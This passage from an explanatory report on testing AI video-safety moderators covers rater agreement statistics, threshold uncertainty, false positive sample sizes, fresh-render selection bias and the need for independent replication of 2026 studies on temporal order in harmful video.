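Raters should watch the whole clip at normal speed, with sound, before judging it. They should then mark where the harm starts and ends, and say whether one frame from that stretch would be enough to recognise it. The tester can use these marks to report separate results for harm in single frames, in continuous takes and in interrupted takes, and to check whether a moderator blocked a clip for the right reason. A moderator that blocks the knife scene because of a red scarf in the last shot has reached the right verdict without detecting the threat.

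The human audit by Cao, Ding and colleagues was careful in several ways, but its raters didn't watch video. Fifty people reviewed 790 chunks, each shown as six stills in a single image. At least three people judged whether each chunk was safe, arguable or harmful, without knowing the prompt or the automatic label. Stills work for a wound or a naked body, but they are less suitable for harm that depends on speed or on something that happened several chunks earlier.

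Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. If two raters each call 10 percent of clips harmful at random, they will agree on 82 percent of clips, mostly because both call them harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two raters agree on 90 percent of clips, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was 0.864 for the verdicts in the audit and 0.792 for the kind of harm.

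Even with good agreement, the treatment of borderline cases can change the results considerably. When the team counted arguable chunks as harmful, its automatic labeller had a precision of 96.1 percent (the share of flagged chunks that were harmful) and a recall of 82.8 percent (the share of harmful chunks that it flagged). When the team counted them as safe, precision dropped to 81.4 percent and recall rose to 87.1 percent. A test report should give both sets of results and keep the disputed clips, since removing them would leave only the easy ones.

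Online raters also need attention checks. Cao, Guo and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of three test questions and discarded ratings given within ten seconds of the start of a four-second clip. They set these rules before collecting ratings, so they couldn't choose the rules that produced the best result. Each test clip received six or seven ratings in each form, and each control clip received five or six. That is enough for a majority verdict but leaves close cases uncertain.

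An automatic judge is cheaper, but it must be independent of the moderator. If the same model labels the clips and then moderates them, its mistakes count as correct answers. Cao, Guo and colleagues checked their judge against a second model, InternVL3-8B, and the two agreed on 81 percent of clips. That figure alone has the weakness described above, because it includes agreement by chance.

A judge that does well on ordinary clips may also fail on altered ones. The judge in that study agreed fairly well with people on videos in the correct order (κ = 0.61) but barely on shuffled ones (κ = 0.07), because it called many of the shuffled videos harmful when people didn't. People therefore need to label both clips in an order pair, but each rater should see only one, since comparing them would reveal the purpose of the test.

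A judge's strictness can affect the results as much as which judge is used. The streaming guard's exposure of 9.85 frames, reported earlier, was measured with a version of SafeWatch adjusted to flag more chunks. At SafeWatch's own threshold, the guard left an average of 0.66 harmful frames, down from 28.84 without moderation. The guard helps a great deal by either measure, but a vendor could choose which result to advertise.

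### How many clips are enough

A threshold chosen from a few clips is unreliable. Cao, Guo and colleagues took the highest frame score from each of their 30 harmless clips and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so the threshold depended on the two or three highest. Resampling the clips therefore moved it anywhere between 0.28 and 0.88.

This uncertainty also affects the main result. With the benchmark's own wording, 26.9 percent of sequential-action prompts produced at least one missed harmful clip in four attempts when the threshold was 0.28, and 61.5 percent did when it was 0.88. The eight-frame check therefore misses some harmful clips across this range, but the exact rate depends on the threshold.

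A low false positive rate is also hard to establish from a small sample. In the test by Cao, Ding and colleagues, the two-stage guard interrupted one of 225 harmless streams, or 0.4 percent. The team used the Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fits such a count. For an observed rate p in n clips, it is

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

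where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 1/225 and n = 225, the result is 1.28 ± 1.20 percent, or 0.08 to 2.47 percent. The upper end is about 30 times the lower end. On a service with a million harmless streams a day, the guard might interrupt fewer than a thousand of them or more than 24,000.

If a moderator raises no false alarms on n harmless clips, the tester can rule out only false alarm rates above roughly 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is f, the chance that all n clips pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once f exceeds roughly 3/n.

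| Harmless clips, none blocked | Highest false positive rate not ruled out (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 145 | 2.0 |
| 225 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

The generated test set that Nahin and colleagues used for SafeLens has 145 harmless clips, so even a perfect result on it couldn't rule out a false positive rate of 2 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless clips without a single error, because a moderator with a rate of 0.1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of getting them all right (0.999 to the power of 3,000). If the moderator makes one error, the tester needs about 4,750 clips. Rates this low matter because unsafe clips are rare on most services, so even a small false positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones.

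These calculations assume that the clips are independent. A tester learns much less from ten versions of the same cooking lesson than from ten different videos, so 3,000 clips from 300 prompts wouldn't be enough. The clips should also resemble what customers make. Harmless clips that are hard to classify, such as stage fights and surgery, belong in a separate group with its own false positive rate, because mixing them in would make the overall rate depend on how many the tester included.

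A test with matched pairs needs far fewer clips to show that order has some effect. Only pairs in which the verdict changes count, and if order had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. In the human study, shuffling changed the majority verdict on 37 clips, 35 of them from block to release. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 million times. Even six changes, all in the same direction, would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

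A statistically significant effect can still be too small to be useful. If a moderator changes its verdict correctly on six of 1,000 pairs and never in the wrong direction, it does respond to order, but it fails on the other 994. The report should give the share of pairs the moderator got right along with the result of the significance test.

### Testing on fresh clips

A video generator produces a different clip, called a render, each time it starts from different random numbers, even if the prompt is the same. Cao, Guo and colleagues found that for 32 percent of prompts, only one of two renders was a harmful clip that passed the check. Testers therefore have to label each render, not just the prompt.

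Choosing examples by their results and then testing on the same renders makes a rate look much too high. If 7.5 percent of renders meet some condition, the chance that at least one of K independent renders meets it is

**1 − (1 − 0.075)ᴷ**

If each render has a 7.5 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is 37 percent in six renders and 64 percent in 13. A tester who reports the best of 13 renders as typical could therefore report a rate of 64 percent instead of 7.5 percent. Cao, Guo and colleagues saw this effect in their own work. When they chose prompts by the results of one render and scored them on that same render, the rate was 46.7 percent. With fresh renders in a later, larger experiment, it was 7.5 percent.

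The human study has a related limit, because its 61 test clips came from the renders the team had used for selection. It shows that people's verdicts on some clips depend on order, but not how strongly order would affect their verdicts on a fresh set.

The same rule applies to thresholds. Cao, Ding and colleagues divided their streams into two groups with no prompts in common, chose the thresholds on one group and measured the results on the other, then swapped the groups. Each stream was therefore tested once, with thresholds chosen without it. When they separated training prompts from test prompts, they also kept each openly harmful prompt together with the version that began with an ordinary scene. Testers should keep matched pairs together in the same way. If the climb out is in the training data and the climb back is in the test data, the moderator may just recognise the bridge.

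### Looking for independent replications

The main 2026 results on order and video safety come from two closely related teams. Yuxin Cao and Wei Song co-wrote both *The Temporal Moderation Gap* and *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. Both studies used small open models. The streaming generator came from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the judge in the shuffle study had 7 billion.

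Cao, Guo and colleagues repeated part of their work on four other open generators. Depending on the generator, 29 to 46 percent of the sequential-action prompts produced a harmful clip that passed the eight-frame check, so the problem is probably not specific to LTX-Video. But each generator rendered each of the 40 prompts only once, and the team used its own judge to decide which clips were harmful.

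*Distributed Implicit Harm*, described earlier, shares no authors with either study and also found videos that viewers judged harmful as a whole but not in parts. This supports the broader claim that moderators need to combine evidence from different parts of a clip. The paper doesn't replicate the shuffle study, because many of its videos may be just as harmful with their scenes reordered.

In a proper replication, a separate team would use a newer commercial generator and have people label new videos in both the original and the reversed order. The team would also include harmless clips that closely resemble the harmful ones, which the shuffle study lacked.
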